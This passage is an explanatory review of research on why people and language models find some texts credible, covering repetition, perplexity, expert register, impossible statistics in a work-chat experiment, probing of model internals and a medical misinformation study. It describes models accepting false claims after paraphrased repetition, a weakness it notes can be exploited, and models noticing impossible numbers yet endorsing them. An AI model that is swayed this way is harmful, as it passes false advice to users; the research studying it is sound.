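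Reading the same page a second time leaves the figure at 70%. Similarly, the students in the 1977 experiment gained no new evidence when the same researchers showed them the same statements again. The mistake behind the illusory truth effect is to treat a repeated statement as if it came from a second, independent source. This habit works well enough when most of the repetition people encounter does come from separate sources.

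### Brain scans and meaningless equations

Ease of reading can't explain why some features make a text more convincing even though they make it harder to read. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Half of the explanations were good, and the others mostly restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the argument. For example, one finding was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves, and the added remark attributed this to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

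All three groups (81 people without training, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. But the untrained people and the students were more satisfied when an explanation included an irrelevant remark about the brain. For the untrained people, this was mainly true of the bad explanations. The experts didn't share this preference and liked the good explanations less when they included the remark.

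In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the quality of two research abstracts. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in its new place. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology didn't prefer the abstract with the equation, but people from the humanities, social sciences and other fields tended to rate it higher.

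Weisberg and colleagues varied technical language and soundness separately, as in the earlier comparison of two discharge notes with two forum posts. The untrained readers showed both a validity effect and a register effect, and a 2026 experiment tests language models in a similar way with statistical language. Unkelbach's idea of a learned sign explains these results better than ease of reading does. Equations usually come from people who can do mathematics, so readers who can't follow an equation have some reason to be impressed by it, even when it is nonsense. Readers who know enough mathematics don't need the sign, because they can see that the equation is nonsense.

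### Predictability as a counterpart of ease

The closest thing to processing fluency in a language model is probably how predictable a text is to it. Developers first train a model to predict text, so for each word in a passage one can calculate the probability that the model gave that word on the basis of the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities in one number. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

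$$\text{perplexity} = \big(p(w_1)\,p(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots p(w_N \mid w_1,\dots,w_{N-1})\big)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a discharge note contains the phrase "Avoid alcohol and smoking", and a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The product is 0.004 and the perplexity is $0.004^{-1/4}$, or about 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. If the last word is "cheese" instead of "smoking", and the model gives it a probability of 0.0004, the perplexity rises to about 22.

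Perplexity behaves like fluency in some respects. A model that has just read a sentence usually gives its words a much higher probability the second time, so repetition lowers perplexity, just as it makes text easier for people to read. Familiar phrasing also lowers perplexity. Low perplexity may be some evidence of truth if the model's training text repeats correct statements more often than any particular mistake. But a popular myth can have lower perplexity than a correct sentence that contains a rare drug name.

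Expert register could have opposite effects on people and models. Clinical shorthand is hard for patients to read, but it follows strict conventions, and a model whose training included many clinical notes may predict it better than a rambling forum post that gives the same advice. If predictability makes a model more likely to accept a claim, a register that slows human readers down could make a text more persuasive to a model.

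There is some evidence that programs built on language models favour predictable text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers, the programs that choose which documents a model will read, gave higher relevance scores to documents with lower perplexity (more predictable text), even when the meaning was much the same. This gives text written by language models an advantage over text written by people. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that most of the models they tested as graders rated low-perplexity answers more favourably than human judges did, whether or not the grading model had written the answer.

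Both results matter in practice because a retriever determines which claims reach the model, but neither shows that a model is more likely to believe a predictable claim. The retrievers scored relevance and the judges scored overall quality, and a well-written answer can deserve a high score for quality even if it contains an error.

The analogy also has limits. The fluency account depends on a feeling of ease that people notice and misinterpret, and language models have no known counterpart to this feeling. Researchers calculate perplexity from a model's predictions, and a model can have low perplexity on a sentence without using that fact when it judges whether the sentence is true. People read easy text faster, whereas a standard model does about the same computation for every word. Colour contrast cannot affect a model that receives only plain text.

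Perplexity also depends on both wording and content. "Cheese" may be improbable in the discharge note because doctors rarely use the word there, or because the advice is medically odd. A model that rates the improbable version as less credible may therefore be responding as a vigilant reader should. To separate the effects of wording and content, an experimenter would have to phrase the same claim in more and less predictable ways and see whether the model's rating changes.

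Unkelbach's experiments suggest an even better test, which is to fine-tune a model on statements where the predictably worded ones tend to be false, and then have it judge new statements that differ only in how often they have been repeated. If the training made the model trust repeated statements less, the model would be using something that predictable wording and repetition share, as the fluency account requires. If the training changed only its response to wording, the two effects would probably have separate causes.

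### Repetition in a simulated news feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the effect of repetition on four small language models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once. The model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated post and three new statements from 1 to 7. The experiment used 100 statements, many different feeds and several repeats of each trial, producing 336,000 ratings.

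Repetition could raise a model's truth ratings without an illusory truth effect. People tend to like things more once they have encountered them, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*, and a model that rated everything familiar more highly would also rate it truer. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore asked for ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs. If repetition raises all four, the model shows something like general liking, but if it raises truth more than the rest, it affects truth in particular. Griffin and colleagues had found the second pattern in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model that is no longer available. It rated repeated statements truer, with no significant change in the other ratings.

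The newer models differed from it and from each other. The table gives the average change in each rating when the model had seen the statement before.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

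Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its ratings of truth more than any other rating. They attribute Qwen's results to a mere exposure effect, since its ratings of importance rose even more than its ratings of truth. Llama rated repeated statements very slightly truer but less important, interesting and positive. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth or importance, and it lowered the model's ratings of how interesting the statements were.

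Gemma's 0.98-point gain in truth ratings may be less specific to truth than the label suggests. Its sentiment rating also rose by 0.70 and its importance rating by 0.61, so much of the gain could be the same general liking seen in Qwen. The part specific to truth may be closer to 0.3 points, if the four scales are comparable. The clearest finding is that repetition raised truth ratings by about a point in two of the models and hardly at all in the other two.

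Gemma also differed from people in that repetition most increased its ratings of the statements it had rated least true. In people, the effect is usually largest for ambiguous statements and smaller for implausible ones. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a statement's rating when repeated from its rating when new. For Gemma at the higher of two randomness settings, a statement rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.6, while one rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1. Limited room at the top of the scale doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because the slope barely changed when they left out the statements with the highest ratings. If Gemma's ratings of new statements reflect information it learned in training, that information did little to protect it against repetition.

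These numbers may not generalise. The models were told to act like a social media user, so their ratings may partly be a portrayal of such a person, and they are far weaker than the best current models. Differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements themselves, while repetition, the model and the type of rating together explained about 6%. The experiment also didn't measure perplexity, so it can't show whether predictability contributed to the rise in truth ratings.

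Repeating a claim can also make a model less likely to keep its original answer to a question. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recorded six models' unaided answers to questions, then gave each model statements that contradicted its answers. For example, one model answered that a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, and was then given a statement that it had 15. The model had to choose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". On a set of questions about well-known subjects, GPT-4 kept its original answer 50% of the time after a single contradicting statement, and 17% of the time when the same statement appeared three times in a row.

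Rewording the statement had a stronger effect than copying it. When GPT-4 read the statement along with two paraphrases, it kept its own answer 11% of the time. It kept its answer 40% of the time after reading three sentences that supported the new answer with extra details, so the length of the text can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT was no more likely to give up its answer after three exact copies than after one, but paraphrases roughly halved the share of answers it kept. Claude 3.5 rarely kept its own answer in any condition, but it chose "uncertain" 42% of the time after one statement and 7% after the paraphrased version.

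An exact copy should be more predictable than a paraphrase, so predictability alone would have made the copies more persuasive. Instead, the models seem to count differently worded statements as separate support. That would be reasonable if the statements came from separate sources, but here software had generated all of them from a single altered answer. Li and colleagues regard the change as an improvement because they want models to follow the text they receive. But it is a weakness in a model that should also notice when the text is wrong, and it can be exploited without forged credentials. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can even reverse a model's preference for the more credible of two sources. A search that returns five news sites' rewrites of one mistaken press release would give a model much the same input as the paraphrases did.

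## An experiment that separates expert language from valid numbers

Statistics offer a good way to test whether a reader responds to a text's expert tone or to its claims. Some reported numbers are impossible given the sample size, which anyone can check with a line of arithmetic. An experimenter can also make a valid number impossible by changing a few digits and leaving the rest of the message alone. Pradhan and Goley did this in June 2026 and measured how far language models followed an analyst who reported such numbers. They conclude that models respond to the register of statistical writing but not to whether the numbers are valid. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because several models partly discounted the one plainly impossible figure.

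### Four sources in a work chat

The model plays an AI assistant in the Slack workspace of a fictional investment firm. The team is considering investing in a company called Aurex and wants to know its customer retention, the share of customers it keeps. Four sources disagree. A partner at the firm gives a personal impression. A colleague passes on one figure from an investment bank and another from an executive at an outside company. An analyst at the firm has calculated a figure from data. The partner then asks the assistant for its best estimate, and the model must give a single number and a brief explanation.

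In the most informative trials, the analyst disagrees with everyone else. The analyst might put retention at 75% while the partner and the outside executive say 45% and the bank says 48%. In the reverse case, the analyst says 49% and the others say 80% to 85%.

Two other scenarios have the same structure. In one, a marketing team wants to know how many dollars of sales an advertising campaign brought in per dollar spent. In the other, a county health department wants to know what share of residents have a fictional virus so it can decide whether to recommend closing schools.

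The experiment tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; OpenAI's GPT-5.4; and two open 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 Think. Stronger models have come out since.

The analyst gives the same estimate in all six versions of the message but supports it differently in each. These are the versions in the investment scenario.

| Version | What supports the figure |
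|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of "my churn model" |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records from 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups |
| Sound method, valid numbers | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
| Sound method, impossible numbers | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Ill-fitting method | Technical terms from a procedure that doesn't suit the question |
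| Ill-fitting method with numbers | The same, with a statistic on how well the model fits its data |

Pradhan and Goley combined these versions with every arrangement of the other sources' opinions, with hints about conflicts of interest and with signs of the partner's seniority, making 2,304 combinations per scenario. They ran each combination 20 times per model with new names, for more than a million trials. However, the impossible numbers appear in only six basic messages, two per scenario. So many trials show precisely how models treat those six messages, but they can't show how models would treat other false statistics.

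### Which of the numbers are impossible

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a share $p$ measured in a sample of $n$, the usual formula is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a retention of 75% and 2,400 accounts, the square root is about 0.0088, so the interval runs from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The interval in the valid message is a little wider, as one would expect after a correction for several customer groups. The impossible one extends only 0.03 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which makes it about 58 times too narrow. The sample it would take is

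$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.0003^2} \approx 8{,}000{,}000$$

A reader needs nothing beyond the message and the formula to see that an analyst with 2,400 accounts cannot have obtained this interval.

The marketing scenario is less clear. The analyst describes an experiment in 14 regions, some with the advertising and some without. The valid message reports a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a result this strong would occur by chance 0.6% of the time if the campaign did nothing. The altered message reports 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible for a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results from every other way of choosing which regions saw the advertising. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

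But the message never mentions a permutation test. It also gives a confidence interval for the return, from 3.1 to 5.3 dollars per dollar spent. With that interval and two groups of seven regions, an ordinary t-test of whether the campaign had any effect gives a p-value of about 0.000003. Under that test, the supposedly impossible p-value fits the rest of the message better than the valid one, so a model that does not object to it has not clearly made a mistake.

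In the public health scenario, the analyst estimates infections partly from traces of the virus in wastewater. The correlation in a check of the analyst's model is 0.71 in the valid message and 0.97 in the altered one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Measurement errors limit how closely such data can agree. Pradhan and Goley put the limit at about 0.75 and the highest published correlation at about 0.87.

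Some published correlations are higher. *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data* reports a correlation of 0.96 between coronavirus levels in Ohio's wastewater and positive tests. *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* reports 0.99 for a hospital, between ten-day averages in wastewater and clinical cases. Averaging over a state or over ten days removes much of the noise, so neither figure is closely comparable to one county's weekly estimate. Still, they make 0.97 suspicious but not impossible. Of the three altered statistics, only the confidence interval in the investment scenario fairly tests whether models ignore an impossible number.

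### How closely models follow the analyst

Pradhan and Goley measure reliance on the analyst with the *Source Preference Index*, which they adapted from research on how people take advice:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{analyst's figure} - \text{consensus}}$$

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose it is 82%, the analyst says 49%, and the model estimates 53.5%. The index is $(53.5-82)/(49-82) = 0.86$, so the model's estimate is 86% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0, and one that gave all four sources equal weight would score 0.25.

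When the analyst was alone, a sound method with valid numbers raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with the bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for OLMo. Some increase is reasonable because an analyst with records of 2,400 accounts has better evidence than a partner with a hunch.

On average the index was 0.56 with valid numbers and 0.51 with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley express the difference as a share of what the numbers add. If $M$ is the index for the sound method alone, $V$ the index after adding valid numbers and $I$ the index after adding impossible ones, they find that

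$$\frac{I - M}{V - M} \approx 0.74$$

Impossible numbers thus had about 74% of the added pull of valid ones. These figures imply that valid numbers added about 0.17 to the index and the description of the method added the other 0.28 of the increase over a bare claim. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible numbers no more credit than no numbers, which would make the 74% figure zero or negative.

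The ratio combines the three scenarios, which differ a good deal. Another of their measures shows the differences. For each source, they calculated how much the model's estimate changed when that source switched between its high and low figures, then expressed this as a share of the total for all four sources. If the sources had equal influence, each share would be 25%. The next table gives the analyst's share in the investment scenario, averaged over trials with and without allies.

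| Model | Bare claim | Sound method | With valid numbers | With impossible numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 29% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 17% | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Adding the impossible interval to the description of the method had almost no effect on Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. A rational reader would respond the same way, by Pradhan and Goley's standard. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave the impossible interval between half and two thirds of the credit they gave the valid one.

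In the other scenarios, the altered numbers were slightly more persuasive than the valid ones. The analyst's average share in marketing was 64% for the method alone, 77% with the valid p-value and 79% with the altered one. In public health, the shares were 65%, 74% and 79%. For a reader who accepts it, a correlation of 0.97 is a stronger reason to trust the analyst than one of 0.71, so we would expect this result if the models didn't treat the altered numbers as errors. The pooled figure of 74% therefore combines one scenario in which half the models gave an impossible number no credit with two in which the altered numbers may be possible.

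A model might also move its estimate toward the analyst's figure without trusting the analyst. People tend to give estimates close to a number they have seen, an effect called anchoring. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source without giving an estimate. Across all three scenarios, the models chose the isolated analyst with altered numbers in 76% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, which anchoring can't explain.

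The investment scenario again stands out. Opus chose the analyst as most credible in 98% of trials with the valid interval, 94% with the method alone and 52% with the impossible interval. Sonnet's figures were 98%, 81% and 72%. Both models chose the analyst less often with an impossible interval than with none. When asked which source it trusted least, Opus never named the analyst with the valid interval but did so in 31% of trials with the impossible one. OLMo still chose the analyst as most credible in 99% of trials with the impossible interval.

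### Jargon, motives and rank

Ill-fitting technical language helped the analyst much less than a sound method did, which counts against the idea that models simply respond to expert-sounding words. In the investment scenario, the analyst describes the result as "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment". To most people this probably sounds at least as expert as a description of sales records. Yet it raised the analyst's average share of influence only from 23% to about 30%, compared with 42% for the sound method. The effect was larger in public health, where the share rose from 37% to almost 50%, and absent or very small in marketing. Most of the models were thus less swayed by ill-fitting technical language than the untrained readers who preferred explanations with irrelevant brain regions. OLMo was an exception when it had to name the most credible source.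 Across all scenarios, it chose the analyst in 78% of trials with ill-fitting jargon and numbers, and in 9% with a bare claim.

Pradhan and Goley replaced the whole description to make these versions, which removed some facts along with the sound method. The investment message keeps the sample size but no longer mentions 18 months of sales records. The models may have responded to the mismatch between the procedure and the question, or to the lack of a concrete account of where the data came from, but both are part of the content.

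Hints about conflicts of interest changed the index by an average of 0.018, and signs of the partner's seniority barely changed it. But the hints are hard to interpret. In one version, the analyst says this is the "Same model I built when I sourced them", and a reader has to work out that the analyst first proposed the investment and would like it to go ahead. In public health, the supposed conflict is that the analyst's model predicted a spring surge two weeks before the state noticed it, which most people would take as a reason to trust the analyst. The only sign of the partner's seniority is a remark about meeting the other partners later that day. These remarks had little influence, but we can't infer much from that about how models would respond to a plainly stated conflict of interest.

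### Noticing the flaw

To find out whether the models could recognise the altered numbers at all, Pradhan and Goley gave them the analyst's message by itself. They told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to review the claim for "any statistical issues". All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. A separate model judged whether each review did so, and it agreed with a human on 95 of 100 reviews.

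In the investment scenario, the models named the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Opus also worked out that it should run from 73.3% to 76.7%. Five models named the problem with the public health correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model named the marketing flaw in more than 23% of reviews, and four of the six did so in 7% or fewer.

The marketing results can't show that models fail to use an ability they have, because the models hardly ever showed that ability. The high scores in public health also call for some caution. A model that called every correlation suspiciously high would do well on the altered message, and the scoring doesn't show how often a model made the same complaint about 0.71. In the investment scenario, the calculations leave little doubt that the models understood the problem.

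The model went from reading one message to reading a thread of several, and from looking for errors to giving an estimate. Because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show that placing the claim among four sources "collapses that capability", as Pradhan and Goley say. The model might have missed the error even in a single message if asked only to estimate retention, and it might have found it in the full thread if asked to review each source. Without testing those two conditions, one can't tell whether the other sources distracted the model or it didn't check because nobody had asked it to.

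Models sometimes noticed the impossible interval while preparing an estimate. The researchers had another model read the written reasoning of five models (GPT-5.4's was unavailable). In the investment scenario, the models questioned the analyst's statistics in 12% to 29% of their reasoning traces. In the other scenarios, no model did so in more than about 6%.

Models that questioned the numbers often endorsed the analyst anyway. In one trial, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and the precision unrealistic, then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and gave 75% as its own estimate. OLMo raised the possibility that the analyst had been "p-hacking" (trying many analyses until one gave an impressive result) and also answered 75%. In the investment scenario, Opus endorsed the analyst in 65% of the traces where it had questioned the statistics,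 Haiku in 77% and Sonnet in 48%.

Someone could doubt the interval and still reasonably endorse the analyst, by concluding that the interval is a reporting mistake and that 2,400 accounts are still better evidence than a partner's impression. It would be more informative to compare the index in trials where the model questioned the interval with the index in trials where it didn't. The percentages are also approximate. When a human independently labelled 100 traces, the human and the model that did the counting disagreed in 19 cases about whether the trace questioned the source. They disagreed less about endorsement, which the model found in 92 traces and the human in 87.

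Turning off reasoning made little difference to the main pattern in the four models that allow it (Qwen and the three Claude models). Pradhan and Goley report that, with or without reasoning, the index for impossible numbers stayed within 0.03 of the index for valid ones in all four. This conflicts with their figures elsewhere in the paper, where Sonnet with reasoning scores 0.64 for impossible numbers and 0.72 for valid ones. For GPT-5.4, which wasn't part of this comparison, the gap is 0.10. These differences are small compared with the effect of describing a method.

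### Telling the models to check

Pradhan and Goley then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The general instruction was to think carefully and evaluate the sources critically. The statistical one was to verify that each source's numbers were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the specific problems in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. They call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, since it requires knowing the errors in advance. It shows how well prompting might work in the best case.

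The general instruction had little effect. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the other two instructions produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", because models that came to trust impossible numbers less also came to trust valid ones less. The table gives the index with no added instruction and with the checklist, averaged over the three scenarios, in trials where the analyst had no allies.

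| Model | Impossible numbers | Valid numbers | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

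With the checklist, the gap between the two columns widened in all six models. If the checklist had caused only general scepticism, the index would have fallen by similar amounts in both columns and the gap would have stayed the same. GPT-5.4 came closest to selective discernment. Its reliance on the analyst fell by almost half when the numbers were impossible and by only 7% when they were valid. Opus became more sceptical in general, but its index fell more than twice as far for impossible numbers as for valid ones.

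With the checklist, Haiku, Qwen and OLMo all relied more on the analyst with valid numbers, and Qwen and OLMo also relied more on the analyst with impossible ones. These results don't look like scepticism. Perhaps the checklist drew the models' attention to statistics, which only the analyst offered.

The statistical instruction fits Pradhan and Goley's description better. With it, Sonnet's index fell by 0.15 for impossible numbers and 0.17 for valid ones, and the indexes for GPT-5.4 and OLMo also fell by similar amounts for both kinds of numbers. Opus again differed, with its index falling by 0.24 for impossible numbers and 0.05 for valid ones.

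Pradhan and Goley are strictly right that no model became clearly less trusting of impossible numbers while keeping its trust in valid ones. But Opus and GPT-5.4 were partly selective, so "blanket skepticism" misdescribes them. Averaging over the scenarios may hide some of their selectivity. If a model treats the marketing p-value as valid whatever the instruction, those trials will shrink the average gap between its trust in valid and impossible numbers, even if it reliably discounts the impossible interval. Pradhan and Goley give no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller changes may be noise.

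### Looking inside two of the models

Anyone can download Qwen and OLMo and inspect them, so Pradhan and Goley looked inside both models for the causes of the behaviour. Both models process text in 64 steps called layers. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. If some pattern in those numbers differs reliably between threads with a sound method and threads with an ill-fitting one, the model has registered some difference between them.

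The researchers looked for such patterns with a *probe*, a simple procedure for reading information from a model's internal numbers. They averaged the lists for threads with a sound method and the lists for threads with an ill-fitting method, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates the two groups. They could then score a new thread by how far its list lay along that direction. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen thread from one group scores higher than one from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

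A probe built to separate sound from ill-fitting methods in one scenario also worked in another, which was the important test. At layer 8, its average score was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, so both models seem to represent some difference between sound and ill-fitting methods that holds across subjects. A probe for valid versus impossible numbers scored only 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo.

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the probe succeeded with methods only because it measured how much jargon a message contained. They counted technical terms and found that the sound version had a lower share of jargon than the ill-fitting one in investment and marketing but a higher share in public health, so a rule based on jargon would favor the wrong version in most transfers. The probe still worked after they removed the direction associated with jargon. It also worked in OLMo after they removed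 the effect of message length, though its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

These checks raise a question about what the internal signal represents. In the main text, Pradhan and Goley say that it tracks register. In an appendix, they call it "methodology-appropriateness" and allow that it may track whether a method suits the question, which is a matter of content rather than register. If it does, the models check some of a text's content but miss other parts.

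The failure of the probe for numbers is harder to interpret. Pradhan and Goley rebuilt it for messages shown in isolation and found that it transferred well between scenarios, with averages of 0.87 and 0.88. They conclude that the models represent whether numbers are valid when they see a message alone, and that this signal disappears when other sources are present. But they counted a probe as successful even if it ranked messages backwards. A probe built on the public health messages ranked every investment message in the wrong order and received a perfect score. What it detects goes with invalid numbers in one scenario and valid numbers in the other, so it isn't a general signal of validity.

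The probe may instead have detected how the numbers look. The altered messages in investment and marketing contain numbers with unusually many digits, such as 74.97 or 0.00003, and the probes for those two scenarios pointed the same way. In public health, the altered number has as many digits as the valid one, and the probes pointed the opposite way. A probe built on marketing also separated the investment messages perfectly. This would be odd if the probe detected the model's recognition of an error, because Qwen and OLMo almost never named the marketing flaw when they reviewed the message.

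Another problem with the conclusion about suppression is that OLMo still held information about whether an interval was valid. A probe built and tested on the investment scenario alone separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly (0.995), even in the full thread. The researchers did not find a single signal common to a narrow interval, a small p-value and a high correlation, but there is little reason to expect one.

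### What changes the answer

A model may represent something without using it. To find out whether the analyst's description affects the estimate, Pradhan and Goley used *causal tracing* on Qwen and partly repeated the experiment on OLMo. They first ran a thread normally and recorded the model's prediction. Then they added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, which changed the prediction. They kept the noise but restored the original internal values at one layer and one part of the text at a time. If restoring a part brought back the original prediction, that part was important to the prediction.

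In Qwen, the words describing the analyst's work were important in the earlier layers, and the position where the model produces its answer became more important around layers 46 to 52. This pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible numbers. Another analysis split the final prediction into contributions from the model's components. When impossible numbers replaced valid ones, no component pushed the answer back toward the consensus.

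These results agree with Qwen's behaviour, since its index was 0.24 for both kinds of numbers. They can't explain why Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 discounted the impossible interval, because outside researchers can't inspect those models in this way. The method also skipped the models' reasoning and measured only the first digit of the predicted answer. This works for 49 and 75, but less well in public health, where an estimate of 10.5 starts with a lower digit than one of 2.8.

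Pradhan and Goley also describe the consensus as a gate that reduces the model's response to the analyst's description. Their evidence is that noise in the description hardly affected the prediction when other sources agreed with the analyst. A simpler explanation is that trusting the description makes less difference to the estimate when the sources agree. If the analyst says 75% and two other sources say 82% and 85%, a model will give a high estimate whether or not it trusts the analyst. They make a similar point about the Source Preference Index, which becomes less sensitive as agreement grows. They then warn that an isolated liar who sounds like an expert has the most influence. The trials do show that a convincing description can outweigh three dissenting sources, which is worrying whether or not the consensus acts as a gate.

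### When in training the habit appears

OLMo's developers published copies of the model from several stages of its training, so Pradhan and Goley could test when the behaviour appears. After pretraining, the reasoning version went through the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, according to the developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a smaller model in the same family was trained on about 200,000 pairs of answers in preference training and 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning.

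The next table gives two differences in the index at each stage when the analyst had no allies: the extra reliance on a sound method over an ill-fitting one, and the extra reliance on valid numbers over impossible ones.

| Stage | Sound over ill-fitting method | Valid over impossible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
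| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the improvement with methods as steady, although it dips after preference training. More importantly, the model already distinguished methods well but numbers hardly at all after learning from worked examples. Preference training therefore didn't create the problem, though it's natural to suspect that models learn to sound rigorous because human judges reward it. After reinforcement learning, the difference for valid numbers was small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error for the earliest and latest stages overlap slightly, so it is unclear whether the model really improved.

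Pradhan and Goley suggest that the cause is the text models are trained on. In published work, the vocabulary of sound analysis usually accompanies good evidence, so a model can learn to treat that vocabulary as a sign of quality. Published numbers are almost always consistent with their sample sizes, so impossible intervals are rare in the training text and a model gains little from learning to spot them. Reinforcement learning might not help either if its problems always supply correct numbers. Pradhan and Goley did not test this explanation. A first test would be to run the same comparison on OLMo right after pretraining, and again after further training on problems in which some of the given numbers are wrong.

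## Clinical notes, social media posts and other tests of style

The discharge note with the cold milk comes from a study that Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Language models accepted false medical advice about five times as often in hospital notes as in Reddit posts. The notes and posts contained different claims, so the difference may not come from the clinical language, although several reports attributed it to that. Researchers who put the same claim into several styles have mostly found smaller or less consistent effects.

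### The Mount Sinai study

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* tested models on three kinds of text. For the first, two physicians added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes from an intensive-care database. For the second, physicians picked 140 examples of health misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums. The third was a set of 300 short clinical scenarios, called vignettes, each with a misleading claim.

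Each text appeared once with a plain request to find medically incorrect or invented information, and ten more times, each time with a different fallacious argument for the claim. One argument was that many people supported the claim, and another was that a senior clinician endorsed it.

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and Reuters's *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20, both with more than a million prompts. The journal's comment, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The study's other numbers support the journal's prompt count. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports 158,000 plain prompts. With eleven versions of each, and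 separate questions about the false claim and the logic, the total is 158,000 × 11 × 2, or about 3.48 million.

Models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of the plain prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes, 8.9% for social media posts, and also low for the vignettes. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of texts. If the rate for vignettes was about the same as for posts, the same models would have accepted the false claim in roughly 21% of prompts had there been equal numbers of all three types.

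Most of the fallacious arguments made models less likely to accept a claim or had no clear effect. Adding that many people supported the claim reduced acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because models have learned that this kind of argument often accompanies bad advice. Only two arguments raised acceptance overall, both slightly. Science-Based Medicine puts the rate at 35% with a senior clinician's endorsement and 34% with a "slippery slope" argument, which warned that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Both raised acceptance in the discharge notes but made little difference in the social media posts.

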